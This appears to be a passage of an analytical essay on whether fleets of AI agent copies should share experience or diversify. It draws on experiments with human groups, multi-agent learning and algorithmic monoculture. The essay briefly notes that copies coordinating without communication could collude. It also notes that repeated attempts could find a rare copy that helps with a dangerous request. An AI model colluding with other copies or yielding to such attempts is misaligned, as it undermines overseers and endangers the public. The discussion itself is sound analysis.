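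In the 12 fully connected groups, all six members saw one another's results after every trial. The 12 partly connected groups each consisted of three pairs. For the first 36 trials, students saw only their partner's results. After that, individuals visited other pairs for three trials at a time.

| Discovery | Fully connected groups | Partly connected groups |
|---|---|---|
| Third ingredient on path A | 50.0% | 91.7% |
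| Third ingredient on path B | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Both | 0% | 58.3% |

Seven partly connected groups made both discoveries, and all seven then combined them. The fully connected groups were ahead at first, but on average they stopped improving after only 35 trials. In almost 70% of cases, students adopted a useful new ingredient within two trials of its discovery. Once a group had progressed some way along one path, the start of the other path offered too little reward to be worth exploring.

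Derex and Boyd also explain why their result differs from Mason and Watts's. On Mason and Watts's map, a person could move from any position to any other in one step, so a group on a low peak could leave it by a lucky jump. In the remedy task, each discovery depended on earlier ones, so a single jump to the other path gained nothing. This suggests that fast sharing does more harm when progress is cumulative, as it is in research or a large software project.

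Derex and Boyd designed the task so that no single path could lead to the best result, and they made learning from others easy. They note that small, isolated communities outside the laboratory lose skills and invent more slowly, so a moderate amount of contact is probably best. The review *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* reports modelling results that support this. It also describes the BaYaka, hunter-gatherers who live in separate camps with occasional exchange between them. The BaYaka use 32 medicinal plants, but researchers found no individual who knew all of them.

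### Contact at intervals

A group can also limit sharing by varying when members see one another's work, without changing who sees whose. Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018), in *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, asked groups of three people to find the shortest route through 25 cities on a map. Each person had 17 rounds of up to 50 seconds. In some groups, members saw one another's latest routes in every round. In others, they saw them in every third round starting with the fourth, or never.

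The last two columns of the table explain how groups succeed. They show how often a person had 22 or 23 of the shortest route's 25 legs correct, and how often the person improved from there.

| Contact | Groups that found the shortest route | Different routes tried | Rounds close to the shortest route | Improved when close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every round | 33.3% | 21.4 | 18.5% | 2.9% |
| Every third round | 48.3% | 27.5 | 10.6% | 8.9% |
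| Never | 44.1% | 30.5 | 8.0% | 7.1% |

People in constant contact got close to the shortest route most often, but then tended to repeat the route they had. People in intermittent contact got close less often, but when they did, they improved their route three times as often. Their average route was as good as that of people in constant contact and better than that of people with no contact. In finding the shortest route, people in intermittent contact differed significantly from those in constant contact, but not from those with no contact.

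The leaders improved most in rounds when contact resumed, even though they had no better route to copy. After a period apart, the others' worse routes contained correct legs that the leaders' routes lacked. A rule that keeps only the best record in a pool would discard those legs.

Bernstein and colleagues then let people store their best route and reload it with one click. The groups now found the shortest route in 39.1%, 39.3% and 38.1% of trials, so the advantage of intermittent contact disappeared. Storage improved the average route but made people explore less. Under intermittent contact, the number of different routes fell by 29%.

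### Sharing answers and sharing facts

Some of the disagreement between the experiments may come from how people use the information they receive. In simulations that Daniel Barkoczi and Mirta Galesic ran in 2016, less efficient networks did better when individuals copied the best solution, while well-connected networks did better when individuals followed the most common one, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *What Makes Groups Successful?*. Following the majority presumably protects variety by itself, since a lone discovery can't spread to the whole group at once.

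Akçakır and colleagues distinguish copying from collaborating. Their agents search a grid of possible solutions, where each agent and each cell has one of 100 skill types. An agent can see the scores of adjacent cells and of nearby cells that match its skill. When it copies, it moves to its best neighbour's position. When it collaborates, it also learns the scores of nearby cells that match its neighbours' skills, then moves to the best cell it knows.

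A line in which each agent had at most two neighbours did better than full connection when the agents mostly copied, but worse when they mostly collaborated. Full connection helped collaboration because it gave each agent access to more skills. Sixteen agents with random skills have about 15 different skills between them, so a fully connected agent can get information about roughly 15% of the more distant cells within range, compared with about 3% for an agent in the middle of a line. Collaborating first and copying later let a well-connected group benefit from both.

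*Facts and Figuring* (Shore, Bernstein and Lazer, 2015) reports an experiment with groups of 16 people, in which dense clusters of contacts led people to gather more varied information but propose less varied theories. If this single result with people also holds for coding agents, a fleet might safely share reports of which builds fail at once, but immediately sharing the first repair that works would carry more risk.

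### SAPIENS

Nisioti, Mahaut and colleagues (2022) applied these ideas to deep reinforcement learning in *Social Network Structure Shapes Innovation*. Their system, SAPIENS, trains ten agents, each with its own neural network, copy of a game and memory of past steps. At the end of an episode, an agent may send a random sample of its memory to each neighbour, which then learns from the sample as if it were its own experience.

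The agents play a game in which they combine elements to create new ones, and later creations earn higher rewards. In the task closest to Derex and Boyd's, an agent can follow path A or path B to a modest reward, or stop partway along both and combine elements from each for a larger one. The table shows how often at least one of the ten agents found the best solution.

| Arrangement | Success |
|---|---|
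| Pairs, with visits between them | 65% |
| Small-world network (local clusters and a few long links) | 30% |
| Ring | 20% |
| Ape-X, with ten actors and one learner | 5% |
| A2C, with ten workers and one learner | 0% |
| Full connection | 0% |

Ape-X and A2C are the closest to a fleet of copies, because one network learns from every agent's experience, and they almost always failed. Part of the gap could come from their training methods, which differ from those of the first three arrangements. Full connection is the fairer comparison with the pairs, because its agents used the same method. The results don't show that the agents needed to share at all on this task, because pairs with visits did not do significantly better than ten agents that shared nothing.

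A second task, in which only one of ten paths led to the highest reward, gave stronger evidence for sharing. The pairs with visits beat every other arrangement, including no sharing. On a third task, with a single path, every arrangement of ten separate learners succeeded, and sharing did not make them clearly faster.

Nisioti and colleagues also counted the distinct records in the agents' memories. On the single-path task, fully connected agents had the most varied memories individually but the least varied as a group. A developer who looked at only one agent's memory would have wrongly concluded that sharing increased variety. But on the task with ten paths, the agents that shared nothing had the least varied records as a group, presumably because each had to rediscover the early steps before it could reach anything new. Fast sharing can therefore reduce or increase the variety of the group's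 records, depending on how much remains to be found beyond the shared discoveries.

Larger groups performed better when partially connected and worse when fully connected. Sending surprising records more often also lowered performance, although prioritizing such records had helped Ape-X's single learner. A record that surprises the sender may not surprise the receiver, so Nisioti's team suggests that receivers recalculate the priorities themselves.

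All these agents kept separate policies. The six robot-hand policies did worse when each learned from all the data, which may be a later example of the same danger on physical tasks. Anthropic's single run without a forum is too little evidence to settle the question for language-model agents.

### Where people are a poor guide to copies

Separation helps a human group because people who work apart tend to do different things. In Derex and Boyd's experiment, three of the 12 partly connected groups failed because all three pairs in each had followed the same path. This is the rate expected by chance, since three pairs choosing at random between two paths would all agree a quarter of the time. If three pairs of AI copies each chose path A with probability 0.99, they would all follow the same path 97% of the time, and later visits would give them nothing to combine.

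A large population could make up for this. With 300 such pairs, there is a 95% chance that at least one would take path B, if the choices are independent and the pair sticks with its choice. But the other 299 or so pairs would mostly repeat one another, and if every pair copied the majority, the pair on path B would abandon it.

The benefit of collaboration also depends on differences between members. In the simulation by Akçakır and colleagues, an agent learns nothing from a neighbour with the same skill, so if all 16 agents had the same skill, collaboration would reveal no additional cells in any network. Copies of an agent with different records in their contexts might still learn from one another. It is unclear how far different contexts can replace different training, and the voting experiments with personas suggest caution.

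In other ways, copies could tolerate separation better than people. A small human community can lose a skill when the only person who has it dies or leaves, but what a copy has learned remains in its saved weights. Copies can also easily exchange complete records when they reconnect, so a long separation need not make the later exchange harder.

Memory may matter more than either. In Bernstein's main experiment, people could see only the latest of their own routes. When participants could reload their best route, intermittent contact lost its advantage. A coding agent is usually closer to the second situation, because its earlier work is in its context or saved in a file. If stored work affects agents as it affected people, pausing the exchange between copies would do little to make them explore, because each would keep refining its own best attempt.

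## Whether a collective should diversify on purpose

If pausing the exchange between copies does little to make them explore, a developer who wants varied experience may have to change how the copies behave. The argument for doing so has five steps:

1. Pooled experience is worth only the part that isn't redundant.
2. Copies in the same situation act alike.
3. The situations that copies meet are correlated.
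4. Nothing cheaper than changing the copies' behaviour supplies the missing variety.
5. The developer must therefore make the copies differ.

The first four claims are all partly true, and each faces a serious objection. The list also omits a premise the conclusion needs, that the new information is worth more than the uniformity the developer gives up.

### Where the repeats pile up

Repeated records can still be worth having because they reduce noise. But a fleet that always takes the action with the best results so far collects most of its repeats where it needs them least. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, studied this with a two-option bandit problem. A thousand users arrive one after another, and each picks the option with the higher average so far. In one version, users see all earlier results. In the other, they all see the same small starting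 sample and, after that, only their own group's results.

Suppose the better option works 60% of the time and the worse one 50%, but in a starting sample of five tries each, the better option succeeds twice and the worse one three times. Every agent then picks the worse option until its observed success rate falls below 40%. Three failures in a row would do this, and there is a 12.5% chance that the next three tries all fail. If the rate doesn't fall early, it settles near 50%, and the fleet learns nothing about the better option from hundreds of further repeats. With ten separate groups, there is a 74% chance that at least one group starts with three failures and tries the better option again.

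In the simulations, society's combined records identified the better option more often when users were in separate groups, and more often still with more groups. Hedden and Raghavan prove that separate groups have this advantage whenever the run is long enough. But all users follow the same rule in both versions, so the result, like Zollman's, supports keeping some records apart for a while rather than giving copies different policies. It also assumes that nobody explores deliberately. Hedden and Raghavan point out that a little randomness, or a small share of users who like taking risks, can be enough to avoid the trap.

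### How alike copies act

Language models choose their words partly at random, but this may not remove the need for deliberate variation. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested how much variety copies can produce when they need it. People and 16 language models were asked to name things such as a city or a letter of the alphabet, without communicating with each other. Some players were rewarded for giving the same answer as another player, and others for giving a different one. The table shows how often two players agreed.

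| Reward | Two people | Two copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| For matching | 31% | 72% |
| For differing | 3.5% | 27% |

Two players who pick letters of the alphabet at random agree 3.8% of the time. An agreement rate of 27% is equivalent to picking at random from fewer than four options.

The models often wrote that they should choose something obscure, but two copies that reason this way may choose the same obscure answer. Telling a model that the other player was an identical copy made little difference on average. A higher temperature reduced agreement, but even at extreme settings the models were still worse than people at giving different answers. They improved when Ballestero's team had them list many valid answers and then pick one at random. Ordinary sampling provides some variety, and better instructions can add more without changing the weights.

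The evidence is less settled for longer answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) also reports that the 50 most similar answers to a question came from about eight of its 25 models on average. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined that work and rejected its claim that metaphors about time fell into two clusters. They found that much of the measured similarity arises because the answers respond to the same prompt, although some remains after allowing for this. Changing the prompts reliably made the answers more diverse by their measures. They leave open whether the broader claim about homogeneity is true.

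### Variety from users and from dividing the work

Users with different problems give copies varied situations and can also cause them to act differently. Some users of a coding agent need their project to run on an old release, while others want the newest. Copies that simply do what seems best for each user will pin the old version for some and install replacement modules for others, so the pool gets records of both repairs. Hedden and Raghavan cite several mathematical results in which deliberate exploration is unnecessary because users are varied enough.

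This doesn't help with an action that looks bad for every user. It also helps less when one event gives thousands of users the same problem, as the setuptools release did. A better repair would be most valuable then, because so many copies could use it.

The claim that nothing cheaper supplies variety is the weakest of the four. A server that assigns different work to each copy avoids the factor of two to four that large uncoordinated groups lose in a search. Another simulation by Hedden and Raghavan shows how well this can work even when every agent has the same beliefs. Firms took turns to hire from 100 candidates in each of 200 rounds, and no two firms could hire the same candidate in a round. The researchers compared three arrangements:

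- All firms started with the same five observations of each candidate.
- Each firm started with its own five observations of each candidate.
- All firms started with everybody's observations.

Firms that shared everybody's observations made clearly better hires than firms in the other two arrangements. By the end, their records were also about as good for identifying the best candidates as those of firms that had started with separate information. Having the same ranking did little harm because a firm that found its favourite taken had to try someone else. A fleet could get a similar effect by letting each copy claim a task or method that the others then leave alone.

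Copies can claim only options that somebody has listed, so a repair that no copy thinks of will go unclaimed. Deliberate changes in behaviour are therefore most useful for finding options that the shared policy would never suggest.

### When different behaviour raises the reward

Dividing the work helps with some goals but not others. In *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025) give each agent one unit of effort to divide among several tasks. One rule turns the agents' efforts on a task into a score, and another combines the task scores into a reward for the team. In a uniform team, all agents must divide their effort in the same way. The table applies this setup to four agents and four tasks.

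| Score for a task | Team reward | Best uniform team | Best varied team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest effort by any agent | Lowest task score | 0.25 | 1 |
| Largest effort by any agent | Average task score | 0.25 | 1 |
| Largest effort by any agent | Highest task score | 1 | 1 |
| Smallest effort by any agent | Average task score | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the first row, each task needs only one agent, but the team has to complete all four. Uniform agents can give only a quarter of their effort to each task, while specialists can complete one each. The last row describes tasks that need every agent, such as moving a whole fleet to a new file format, so specialising gains nothing. More generally, Amir and colleagues proved that a team benefits from different behaviour when concentrated effort raises the task scores and the team reward favours an even spread of scores. Their simulations supported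 this result. In a game of tag with two chasers and two runners, for example, having different chasers helped when the reward required catching both runners.

The third row's case against variety assumes that the team knows in advance how its efforts will turn into rewards. In research, where only the best result matters, variety can still help if the team doesn't know this. Suppose that four methods each have an independent 30% chance of working, and that one agent is enough to test a method. Four agents have a 76% chance of finding a method that works if each tests a different one, but only a 30% chance if they all test the same one.

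Agents can also behave differently with the same weights. When agents with a shared network could sense one another, they learned to divide the work, and the advantage of separate networks disappeared. Separate networks also need more experience, because what one agent learns no longer directly improves the others. A developer who wants copies to specialise should therefore first try showing each copy what the others are doing. This depends on the reward giving each copy a reason to do something different, and Anthropic's undirected researchers had no such reason.

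### What uniform behaviour is worth

Uniformity greatly reduces the amount of testing needed. Jason Clinton of Anthropic explained that every server running a Claude model loads the same file, which never changes (quoted in Willison 2024). Suppose a developer wants to be 95% confident that a model deletes files by mistake in fewer than one task in 1,000. About 3,000 representative tests without a deletion are enough, and the result applies to every copy that does similar work. If the fleet contains 20 variants that may have different faults, testing each one separately would take about 60,000 runs. Similarly, Hedden and Raghavan argue that hiring discrimination is easier to find and correct when it comes from one algorithm than when it results from many algorithms interacting.

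Consistency also matters to users and to businesses that build products on a model. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, treats Claude's decisions as "more like policies than individual choices" because many people with different intentions send similar messages. It suggests imagining 1,000 users sending the same message. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse them even if only one sender in a million would cause harm.

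Variation among copies would undermine a policy of refusing dangerous requests. If copies refuse a dangerous request 99.9% of the time, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting help at least once. Many independent attempts would help an attacker find the rare copy that agrees, just as they help a varied population find rare faults.

Copies that act alike can also predict one another. In the game that rewarded matching answers, copies agreed 72% of the time without communicating. Two coding agents that lost contact could rely on this to choose the same file name or resume work in the same place. A higher temperature made copies better at differing but worse at matching, so a developer who adds randomness loses some of this benefit. However, Ballestero and colleagues note that coordination can also help agents collude.

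### When all copies fail together

Algorithmic monoculture is a situation in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a region's harvest if everyone grows the same crop. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that a monoculture can do harm even without such a shock. Switching to a shared algorithm can make a group's decisions worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate for any one member who uses it alone.

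Two different code review programs can together catch more faults than two copies of a better one. If a program misses 5% of faults and its copy misses the same ones, the pair still misses 5%. Two different programs that each miss 8% of faults together miss only 0.64% if their misses are independent.

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel, Kumar et al., 2022) examines who suffers from such shared errors. It defines outcome homogenisation as the extent to which the same people or groups get bad outcomes from every decision-maker. If three services each fail 10% of their users, independent failures would leave 0.1% of people without a working service, and identical failures would leave 10%. In the paper's tests, sharing training data reliably increased homogenisation. Sharing a foundation model (a large general model that developers adapt to particular uses) had mixed effects that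 depended on how it was adapted. Real decision-makers do share systems. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) reports that more than 60% of Fortune 100 companies used the same service to screen job applications.

Hedden and Raghavan think critics exaggerate the danger of monoculture in hiring. With a fixed number of jobs, the same number of people remain jobless whether firms use one algorithm or many, because a firm whose first choice is gone hires the next person on the list. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds how much a hiring market can lose when firms act selfishly, and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk there. Competition also gives each firm a reason to look for information that its rivals lack.

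A fleet of copies of one agent lacks two protections. Losses in one place aren't offset by gains in another, since a fault that deletes one customer's files doesn't give any other customer working files. The copies also can't switch to a different model when they notice that the others are making a mistake.

Suppose that each of a million copies has a 1% chance of failing on any given day:

| Fleet | What happens |
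|---|---|
| Copies fail independently | About 10,000 fail every day |
| All copies fail together | None fail on 99% of days, and a million fail on 1% |
| Two halves fail independently of each other | Half the fleet fails on 1.98% of days, and all of it on 0.01% |

The average is 10,000 failures a day in every row. Joint failure is worse if harm grows faster than the number of failures, as when hospitals can do the work of a few broken systems by hand but not of all of them at once. If harm is proportional to the number of failures, spreading them out does not reduce the average harm, and a joint failure may be easier to notice and repair.

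Protecting a fleet against joint failure takes a different kind of variety than exploration does. If 5% of copies behave unusually, the other 95% still fail together, and the unusual 5% may fail too if the flaw is in the weights they share. Protection requires a substantial part of the fleet to run on a system with different faults. A second model from another company doesn't guarantee different faults, since models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes.

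### Varying only part of the fleet

Having a small group of copies explore is much less wasteful than varying every copy, because the whole fleet can adopt whatever the group finds. Fifty thousand explorers can discover as much in a fleet of ten million as in a fleet of one million, so the share of explorers can shrink as the fleet grows. Failed experiments can still hurt the explorers' users. The developer could limit this harm by restricting explorers to tasks that are easy to undo, or to users who have agreed to take part.

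Another option is to vary the policies only in training and release just one, as in the robot-hand experiments. This works only if the other policies stay close enough to the released one to supply usable data. The training environment must also contain the problems that matter, and a simulator won't contain faults that arise after it is built, such as a library that breaks. When such a fault appears, a developer could copy an affected project into an isolated environment and let varied agents try repairs there. The customer would have to permit the copying, but would see only the repair that worked best.

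Copies can also differ in their tasks and methods while keeping the same values and rules. Anthropic's constitution already works roughly like this. A business may give Claude a persona or change some of its default behaviour, but may not tell it to abandon its principles. A short list of absolute prohibitions applies regardless of instructions, and Anthropic accepts that these will sometimes give the wrong result for the sake of predictability. A coding fleet could likewise vary which files its agents read first or which repair they try, while keeping the same standards of honesty and limits on deleting data.

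How well this separation holds depends on how the developer creates the variation. Anthropic reports that training Claude in even narrow behaviour often has broad effects on the model's understanding of what it is. Training several sets of weights to prefer different repairs could therefore also change their values. Giving the same weights different instructions seems safer, especially task-specific ones such as different first search queries, which did more than general personas.

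### An exploration budget

Suppose that 5% of copies explore and each of them gets 10% less done. The fleet then loses 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%, of its output. Ten days of exploring cost 5% of one day's output, and a discovery that raises everyone's output by 1% repays this in five days. In general,

days to repay = (share exploring × loss per explorer × days exploring) / gain

Exploration may also find nothing. If q is the chance that a ten-day trial succeeds and the fleet benefits from a success for L days, the trial pays on average when

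q × gain × L > share exploring × loss per explorer × days exploring

If a 1% gain lasts 60 days, the trial must have a success rate above 8.3% to be worthwhile. But L should include only the head start that exploring provides. If ordinary copies would have found the same improvement three days later, even a successful trial gains only 3% of a day's output and loses 5%.

The developer also has to recognise an improvement of 1%. In a fleet of a million copies that each complete 20 tasks a day, the 50,000 explorers attempt ten million tasks in ten days. If the standard policy succeeds half the time, a 1% improvement means a rise from 50% to 50.5%. Detecting this with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 78,500 independent tasks per variant, with the rest of the fleet as the comparison. The explorers could test about 127 variants in that time. Around three would look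 significantly better by luck even if none actually were, so the developer would need to test the winners again.

Giving each explorer its own variant would produce too little data on each one, because an explorer completes only 200 tasks in ten days. To measure a small improvement, a few hundred explorers should try the same change. When looking for security flaws, however, one reproducible example can be enough, so it makes sense for 50,000 explorers to all behave differently.

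Exploration may do more harm by destroying data than by reducing output. Suppose one exploratory task in a million destroys data that the standard policy would have left intact. Ten million exploratory tasks would then cause about ten such losses. A successful trial whose benefit lasts 60 days gains the equivalent of 12 million ordinary tasks and gives up one million, for a net gain of 11 million. The ten losses would cancel that gain if each did as much harm as 1.1 million ordinary tasks do good. Harm that large is plausible for a hospital's records but unlikely for a hobby project, so the same fleet could reasonably explore for some customers and not for others.
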